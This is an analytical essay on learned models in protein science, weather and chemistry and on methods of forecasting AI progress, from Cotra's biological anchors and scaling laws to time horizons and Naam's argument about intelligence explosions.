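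Other learned models have used other data to fill some of these gaps. DeepMind's AlphaMissense (2023) adapts AlphaFold to classify mutations as probably harmful or harmless, although it doesn't predict how a mutation changes the structure. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) generates thousands of the shapes a protein may take, in about an hour on one graphics processor. Microsoft trained it on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, laboratory measurements of stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics. BioEmu takes less computing to use than simulation does, but training it required 200 times as much simulation as Anton's famous run. It predicts the shapes and how common they are, but not the order or speed in which the protein moves between them.

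### Learned weather models

A learned weather model avoids the short time steps that make a fine grid require so much computation. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) starts with the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points spaced 28 kilometres apart at the equator. It predicts the state six hours from now, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes GraphCast 40 steps and less than a minute on one AI chip. The European Centre's physical model takes 1,920 steps and about an hour on hundreds of processors.

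DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017, taken from a data set called ERA5. The European Centre made ERA5 by running a physical model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The model also filled in values where nobody had measured anything, so GraphCast depends on physical simulation for its training data. In tests on later years, GraphCast was more accurate than the Centre's best single forecast for 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead.

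Because DeepMind trained GraphCast to minimise the average squared error, its forecasts become blurred. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the prediction with the smallest expected error is a weak storm spread over both paths. GenCast, which DeepMind published in 2024, starts from random noise and refines it in several rounds into one plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Different noise produces a different forecast, and together the forecasts show how likely each path is. GenCast beat the European Centre's physical ensemble on 97 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and lead time. It produces one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip.

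The European Centre put its own learned model, the AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. The Centre reports that the AIFS is up to 20 percent more accurate than its physical model on some measures and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast, not counting the energy used to produce the training data. The AIFS has a coarser grid, at roughly 30 kilometres instead of 9. The Centre still runs the physical model alongside it, and uses the physical model to combine the latest observations into the starting state that both models need.

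Learned models have more trouble with weather unlike anything in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet on data without any strong tropical cyclones. It could not forecast the strongest ones, and predicted weaker storms instead. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, it forecast them there reasonably well, so it could transfer what it had learned from storms elsewhere. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the European Centre's physical model was better than GraphCast and other learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate the records, and by more when the old record was broken by a wide margin. The equations that a physical model solves still hold in unprecedented weather.

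### Learned forces and learned functionals

Chemists can generate training data by computer. They usually aim to train a program, called a learned potential, that gives the energy and forces DFT would give, without solving for the electrons.

Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe a family of potentials that Meta trained on almost 500 million structures, including molecules, crystals and catalysts. The program represents each atom by a list of numbers. In each layer of the network, atoms within 6 angstroms of each other exchange information and update their lists. The last layer turns the lists into the total energy E, and the force on an atom at position x follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves:

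F = −dE/dx

Each atom has a limited number of neighbours, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms, whereas with DFT it grows with the cube of that number. Wood and colleagues say this cuts the computing time from hours to less than a second.

The largest set of molecules behind UMA is OMol25. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, report that it contains over 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. These took 6.6 billion core-hours, mostly on otherwise idle servers in Meta's data centres. The same work would take about 20 days on as many cores as LineShine has. The average calculation covered 50 atoms and took about 45 core-hours. By the cube rule, a single DFT calculation on 1,000 atoms would take a few hundred thousand core-hours. The small UMA model of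 March 2026 handles a system of that size 24 times a second on one Nvidia H100.

Even at this speed, UMA is slow for molecular dynamics. At 24 steps a second, with each step covering 1 femtosecond, it simulates about 2 nanoseconds a day, so simulating a millisecond would take about 1,300 years. Anton 3, using a simple force field, simulates 100 microseconds a day for a system a thousand times larger. Learned potentials have removed most of the computation needed for each step at DFT's level of accuracy, but the steps still have to be computed one after another.

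Wood and colleagues tested UMA on structures that differ from its training data and compared the errors with rough targets for practical use. The table shows their results converted to kcal/mol.

| Test | Small model (2026) | Medium model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules with new chemical formulas | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Pieces of protein that contain metals | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Molecules sticking to unfamiliar catalysts | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
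| Gases sticking inside unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks | 7.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. An error of 7 kcal/mol changes the predicted strength of binding at room temperature by a factor of over 100,000, so UMA could not reliably rank these materials unless most of its errors cancel. It does very well on catalysts, though, and the results for proteins with metals are impressive given that Levine and colleagues deliberately left such proteins out of the training data. In another of their tests, the error in the forces was almost seven times as large for unfamiliar chemical reactions as for new chemical formulas. Reactions involve breaking bonds, which is where ordinary force fields fail and chemists most need a substitute for DFT.

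The 6-angstrom limit also causes errors. If a molecule starts 7 angstroms from a catalyst, UMA treats the two as having no effect on each other. The March 2026 version reduced the small model's error for widely separated molecules from 195 to 32 millielectronvolts (4.5 to 0.7 kcal/mol), so better design can fix part of this problem. The rest may require more training data. Wood and colleagues found that enlarging the biggest models hardly helped any more, and they suspect the data set was too small.

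These figures measure how far UMA is from DFT, which has errors of its own. A model that matched DFT perfectly would repeat DFT's mistakes about FeMoco's lowest-energy state. To do better than DFT, chemists need training data from a more accurate method.

Microsoft took that route with Skala, released in 2025. Skala is a neural network that replaces the exchange-correlation functional, the part of DFT for which nobody knows the exact formula. The program still solves for the electrons, so Skala is a learned component inside a simulation. Microsoft trained it on about 150,000 energy differences, most of which it calculated for small molecules with methods at the level of coupled cluster. On a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error was about 1 kcal/mol, which is chemical accuracy. On a broader set of reactions, it was about as accurate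 as the best hybrid functionals, which include a Hartree-Fock calculation and take more computing time. Skala's computing time grows with the size of the molecule at about the same rate as simpler DFT's.

Skala is trained on the results of CCSD(T) calculations, whose computing time grows as N⁷. Microsoft runs these calculations once, and only for small molecules. Users then get similar accuracy for some properties with computing time that grows as N³. This works if the electrons in a large molecule behave much like those in many small ones. The training data consisted mainly of molecules made of light elements, so the results are not evidence that Skala works for clusters of metal atoms. CCSD(T) itself is unreliable for many of these clusters, so more training data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

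### Virtual cells and the linear baselines

Cell biologists cannot get training data from simulations, because no simulation of a human cell is accurate enough, so they have to do experiments. In the most common kind, they switch one or two genes on or off in many cells and measure how active every gene in each cell is. Since 2023, several groups have trained large neural networks on data from tens of millions of cells, hoping that the networks would learn enough biology to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried.

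Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these networks and two other deep-learning models in *Nature Methods* in 2025. One data set came from leukaemia cells in which Thomas Norman and his colleagues had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The study compared these predictions with a rule that adds the effects of the two genes. If gene A alone raises the activity of gene X by 1 on a logarithmic scale and gene B alone raises it by 2, the rule predicts a rise of 3 for both together. All seven models had larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

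They also did badly at finding pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is the main reason for studying pairs. In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None was consistently better than a simple linear model, or even than predicting the average response to changing the other genes. The linear model did better when it was given data from the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Learning from cells whose genes had not been changed added little.

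Later work partly confirms this and partly disputes it. Ramon Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) pointed out that many gene changes have similar side effects, for example because they all stress the cell or slow its growth. A model can score well by predicting these shared effects, even if it has learned nothing about the particular gene. When the researchers corrected for this, they found that predicting the effects of untested genes was much harder than the usual scores suggest.

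Henry Miller and colleagues (2025) blame the scores for the opposite error. Most genes hardly react to any one change, so a measure that counts all genes equally rewards a model for predicting the average response. When they gave more weight to the genes that do react, deep-learning models beat the simplest baselines. Several of these researchers work for Shift Bioscience, a company that develops such models. Beating the average response is also easier than beating the best linear model. But their criticism of the measures is reasonable.

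The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported progress in 2025 with State, a model it trained on experiments with over 100 million cells. The institute said State beat linear baselines at predicting how a known change would affect a new type of cell. This is useful, but easier than predicting the effect of an untested gene. In a public contest the institute held the same year, some participants found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions in ways that had no biological justification. For now, the dispute over how to score these models makes it hard to measure how fast they are improving.

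### Why forecasts fail in both directions

A forecast based on computing power in 2018 would have greatly underestimated progress in protein structure prediction. That year AlphaFold 1 scored just under 60 on the hardest proteins, and two years later AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, gaining 27 points would have required about 10,000 times the computing power, or ten years at the growth rate they found in that field. Their data included both AlphaFold systems, so a forecaster who had only the earlier data would probably have expected an even longer wait.

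Extrapolating from AlphaFold to cells makes the opposite mistake, because proteins were an unusually good case for a learned model. Biologists had spent fifty years measuring structures and putting them in one public archive, predictions could be checked against those measurements, and millions of related sequences contained evolutionary clues to structure. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form 200 million pairs, and the response to altering each pair may differ between cell types. The data set in the first test covered 124 pairs in one cell type.

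Faster computers can help close such a gap only where a trustworthy calculation can replace the experiment. Meta could produce 140 million DFT results because the method already existed, and with more computing power it could produce more. More data on the effects of gene changes must come from laboratories, and its growth depends on the price of sequencing and how fast people or robots can handle cells.

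## Forecasting AI from computing power

Builders of language models, unlike builders of virtual cells, could start with data that already existed, because people had already written large amounts of text. For years they made progress largely by training bigger networks on more text. This suggests a way to forecast AI without simulating a brain. A forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level AI needs, using the brain only for comparison, and then works out when somebody will be able to pay for it.

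### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which does the first processing of what the eye sees. He judged that a program doing the same work, detecting edges and movement ten times a second, needs about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its power at 10^14 instructions per second. He then extended the trend in computer prices to find when such a machine would be affordable.

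Forecasts made with this method have varied. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s.

Hardware passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power long ago. A single Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, ten times his estimate. But the chip does nothing intelligent until somebody has trained a program to run on it. His estimate covers only running the program, and training it takes far more computation than answering one question.

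### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the total number of operations needed to train a transformative AI model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her four-part calculation.

1. She estimated the FLOP needed to train the model with the methods of 2020.
2. She assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and level off after a millionfold increase.
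3. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years, up to a limit.
4. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

The model becomes affordable in the year when spending, multiplied by the FLOP per dollar, reaches the amount still needed.

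The first part was the hardest. Cotra used six estimates of how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, called them biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
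| Genome | The same power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low. A parameter is an adjustable number in a network, such as the strength of a connection. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change in the network's parameters helped. Feedback is immediate for a program that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

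At Moravec's rate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. OpenAI used about as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's median for even the lowest anchor is 100,000 times higher, partly because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's.

Her model gave a probability of about 8 percent that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

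In a simplified version of Cotra's forecast, training takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP under the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so training would have cost $300 quadrillion. A developer with $1 billion would have been short by a factor of 300 million, or about 28 doublings. If hardware and algorithms each double what a dollar achieves every two and a half years, and spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, the gap closes in about 2044. Hardware, algorithms and spending each supply about a third of the doublings.

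### Does the brain's figure mean anything for an algorithm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized this whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, counting the brain's operations is no better, because a machine may use computation in a completely different way. How much it needs depends on its algorithm, which nobody can know before it is discovered. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first.

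Cotra could accept much of this. Her model estimated when people could afford to train a single huge network by brute force with known methods, and any cheaper route would bring the date forward. She said the model probably underestimated the chance of AI arriving by the later dates, because researchers would have found other ways by then. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper limit on how long AI will take. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes 2050 an odd choice for a median.

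Some of the anchors are also hard to defend as limits. The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, since nematodes did most of the computing in the history of animals. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that a computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate an environment, which could take far more computation than storing text. Repeating evolution could therefore take more than 10^41 FLOP.

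*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues Yudkowsky's side and explains when rough estimates work. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, and each is independently too high or too low by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. This works only if every guess has some connection to reality. Averaging six anchors does not help if the process that produced them was unsound, and the essay cites the nematodes as a sign that this process was.

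A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, made a narrower criticism that may be the most damaging. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports that Cotra put the algorithms of 2020 at about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Most of her reference points compared other technology with its natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained almost no information about the algorithms of 2020. Yudkowsky had already raised a more general form of this objection.

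The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model merely restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough doublings, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. The complaint is fair for the distant dates, but hardware supplied only a third of the doublings in the simplified example.

### Which numbers proved wrong

Cotra soon shortened her own forecast. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. One reason was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computing as she had assumed. But according to the update, most of the change came from her new view that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to be transformative, and that developers could train it with short horizons.

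Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on than any other part of her forecast. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed test more easily than to a distant goal.

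In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. He finds that she was close on spending and hardware prices, but that algorithms improved by 200 percent a year instead of 30. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, which over five years compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. Alexander explains that progress on an easy task such as AlexNet's slows once researchers have found the obvious improvements, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

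In the simplified example, the date moves from 2044 to 2032 if algorithms improve threefold a year and nothing else changes. Correcting only the starting price moves it from 2044 to 2041. A compute requirement a thousand times higher or lower would shift the 2032 date by just four years, because the choice of anchor matters less when effective compute grows faster.

Alexander concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's forecasts. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extension of Cotra's model that lets AI speed up AI research. Alexander cites *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which reran Davidson's model with newer numbers and moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030.

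But the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that AI systems could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in late 2024, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground in evidence. The forecast therefore still depended on the number that Yudkowsky said nobody could know, though Crox estimated it from what existing AI could do rather than from the brain.

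Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether a new method kept short timelines plausible. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which lets them spend more computation on each question. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that this test-time compute is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had used a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Alexander considers test-time compute too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, though larger networks of a known kind did get a long way, as Cotra expected.

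### Scaling laws

Forecasters can also leave the brain out entirely and measure how networks improve with size. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the loss closely follows

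L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP. Researchers at Epoch AI re-analysed the data in 2024 and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table uses those values and, for each amount of training compute, the N and D that minimise the loss.

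| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2.03 | 13.1% |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 14.1% |
| 10^25 | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.86 | 15.6% |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a third of the avoidable loss, L − E. The last increase in the table lowers the total loss by only about 1 percent. The returns diminish sharply, as in chess and weather forecasting, but very regularly, which is why companies were willing to spend so much on the next tenfold increase.

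The table also shows why data may run short. Cotra relied on an earlier scaling law, under which the data needed grows as N^0.8 and a network ten times larger takes 63 times as much computing to train. If data has to grow in proportion to N, as Hoffmann and his colleagues found, it takes 100 times as much. A reader of Cotra's update noted that her median model needed 22 trillion data points, while Nostalgebraist had estimated that only 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available. That estimate was too low, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, but 50 trillion would be harder to find.

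*Now THIS is forecasting* describes Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which links a model's loss to a date for human-level AI by assuming that a model is as competent as a person at a task if nobody can tell its output from a person's. Suppose an ideal judge reads a human text and tries to decide whether the model wrote it. Each token adds, on average, L − E to the natural logarithm of the odds against the model. Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of ln(100), or about 4.6. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, L − E is about 0.095, so the judge needs about 49 tokens. According to the formula, it would take a training run of about 10^38 FLOP for the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a long report.

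Real judges are much worse than ideal ones, and the estimate of training compute depends heavily on how much worse. If people need ten times as much text as an ideal judge, the required compute falls by a factor of 400,000, to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Nobody knows this "human slowdown factor" at all precisely. The Direct Approach therefore still depends on an uncertain estimate of how well people judge text, even though it avoids uncertain estimates about the brain.

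### What happened to capabilities

While the loss crept down, the tasks that models could do changed a great deal. Single tests are poor at tracking this, because models soon get nearly everything right. Anson Ho and his colleagues dealt with the problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by placing models and tests on one scale. A model with capability c gets an expected score of

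1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results.

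| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | none published |

The index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI (2026) links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. The time horizon has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that it has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

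The horizon grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while training compute grew perhaps tenfold at most. The scaling law for loss would not have predicted this. Better training methods and longer reasoning must have contributed much of the gain, and measuring by task length magnifies small improvements in reliability.

Both measures are weaker at the top of the range. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected a fault in its method that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter. Its tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much real work. A 50 percent success rate is also far below what most employers need. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success means a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 percent and 14 minutes at 99 percent. The index,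 like Elo, has no natural unit, so its steady rise does not show whether progress is linear or exponential.

### How much is hardware, how much money and how much method

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Crox's summary of Epoch AI's estimates can be used to split effective compute into its sources. The table shows each source's share, calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply.

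| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6 times | 9 months | 36% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.35 times | 28 months | 11% |
| Remainder, such as longer runs | 1.3 times | 31 months | 10% |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 8 months | 42% |
| Effective compute | about 14 times | 3 months | 100% |

Cheaper hardware, the trend on which Kurzweil built his argument, accounts for about 11 percent of the growth. (Crox notes that, by other measurements, hardware price-performance improves by as much as 1.6 times a year, which would raise its share to 18 percent.) Increased spending contributes about three times as much, but spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Training runs cannot keep getting longer either, because a model that takes years to train is out of date by the time it is finished.

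The largest share is also the least certain. In 2024, Ho and his colleagues estimated from over 200 language models that the computing needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their Rosetta Stone paper measured capabilities instead of loss and found somewhat faster progress. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year, which would be a halving every two months. He was measuring catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can match an earlier model with less computing. Those developers can train on the earlier model's output and already know what works, so his rate need not apply to a company building the world's most capable model.

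In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and his colleagues investigated why AI training became, by one estimate, 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other published improvements added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

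Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older networks called LSTMs at several sizes, and the transformers' loss fell faster as computing power grew. Because the two designs have different scaling exponents, the transformers' advantage grows with the size of the model, as multigrid's does with the size of the grid. Counting this effect, Gundlach and his colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

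This changes the meaning of the 42 percent in the table. If much of the gain from better algorithms appears only in large models, developers would not have obtained it without the growth in hardware and spending. The split between computing and algorithms therefore assigns each a share of past progress, but it does not show how much progress would continue if either stopped improving.

### What a slowdown would do

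Spending growth will probably slow within several years, as money and electricity become harder to find. How much this would delay AI depends on the link between algorithms and computing. Suppose time horizons double every four months and computing supplies 58 percent of the growth in effective compute, as in the table. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of working time, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings.

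| Growth of computing power | If algorithms improve regardless | If algorithms depend on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 months | 14 months |
| Half the present rate | 19 months | 27 months |
| No growth | 32 months | never |

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the economists Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how long a slowdown in computing growth would delay AI progress. Computing power and AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete reliably, both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The economists show that if spending on computing also drives algorithmic progress, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computing power. They then apply OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, in which growth slows. In one case, AI reaches 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than it would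 if the past trend continued. Their model assumes that AI won't greatly speed up its own development, so it will overstate the delay if AI does.

Crox also assumed that growth in training compute would slow from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and that algorithmic progress would slow by less. This barely changed his central date, because in his model AI automates most research before the slowdown has had much effect. The margin is narrower in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which extended a 170-day doubling time to month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability. This gave a date four years away, about when the growth of computing power was expected to start slowing. Timelines therefore tend to be either short or very long, because a slowdown comes too late to matter much if AI needs only a few more years at the present pace, but could greatly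 lengthen the wait if AI needs a little more time than that.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, no longer bases its estimates of the computing power AI needs on the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) likewise forecast that progress would be a good deal faster in 2026 than in 2025, revising an earlier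 expectation that it would be slower.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, gets much later dates. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. The median arrival date, assuming AGI does arrive by then, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Together, the experts' two medians imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

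Some of the difference comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Automated Coder only has to replace programmers. Expecting the Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 is consistent only if success at programming spreads slowly to other work. The AI Futures Project assumes it spreads fast, because automated programmers would speed up AI research.

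There are reasonable arguments for the slower view. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) accepts that AI will soon outsmart people, but argues that much of the knowledge AI still needs is not online and that new power stations and factories take years to build. But people who hold the slower view have recently been wrong. The institute says that results on recent tests suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. This is good evidence against forecasts that the tests will stay hard, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will do whole jobs, because few of the tests measure that ability.

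## Does computational difficulty rule out an intelligence explosion?

The forecasts with the earliest dates assume that AI will soon speed up AI research. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would then follow "unquestionably". In 2014 Ramez Naam argued that it would not, because designing a better mind is probably one of the many problems whose difficulty grows faster than their size.

### The analogy with chemistry

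Naam notes in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet molecules are still hard to simulate. Exact solutions are out of reach, and he says the computation required by even the fastest approximate methods grows as N². If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, he reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking until the AIs levelled off at twice the intelligence of the first. He expects a takeoff only if the difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly.

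The analogy has weakened since then because, for many molecules, chemists now have methods whose computing time grows almost in proportion to the molecule's size. A bigger problem is that nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows with its intelligence, or agreed on a unit of intelligence. Chemistry shows that an important problem can be steeply non-linear, but it provides no exponent for designing a mind.

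### A model that reproduces Naam's percentages

Naam gives no formula, but it is possible to reconstruct one. Suppose a mind of level I takes I^k units of work to design from scratch. The human team has level 1, every designer works for the same length of time, and a designer of level I does I times as much work as the team. If the team can just manage a mind of level 2, it does 2^k units of work in that time. An AI of level I then does 2^k·I units, so

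(next I)^k = 2^k·I, which gives next I = 2·I^(1/k)

For k = 2, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. The second AI is 41 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 19 percent more intelligent than the second, and the limit is twice the level of the first AI, as Naam says.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's original 2014 wording, in which the new AI is "only 70% as intelligent as itself", meaning less intelligent than its designer. In the model, the new AI is 141 percent as intelligent as its designer and 71 percent as intelligent as a full doubling would have made it. Naam probably compared it with the full doubling by mistake. He later corrected the passage, and the error does not affect the conclusion that the gains shrink.

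The limit depends heavily on k, as the following table shows.

| Exponent k | Levels of the first four AIs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| 1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 |

The sequence converges for any exponent k above 1, but at k = 1.1 its limit is a mind 2,048 times as intelligent as the team. We can therefore infer little from convergence alone about how far self-improvement could go.

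The levelling off also depends on each AI starting from scratch and stopping after a fixed time. Engineers usually improve what they already have. If reaching level I still takes I^k units of work in total, but earlier work counts, and an AI of level I works at a rate c·I, then

d(I^k)/dt = c·I, which gives dI/dt = (c/k)·I^(2−k)

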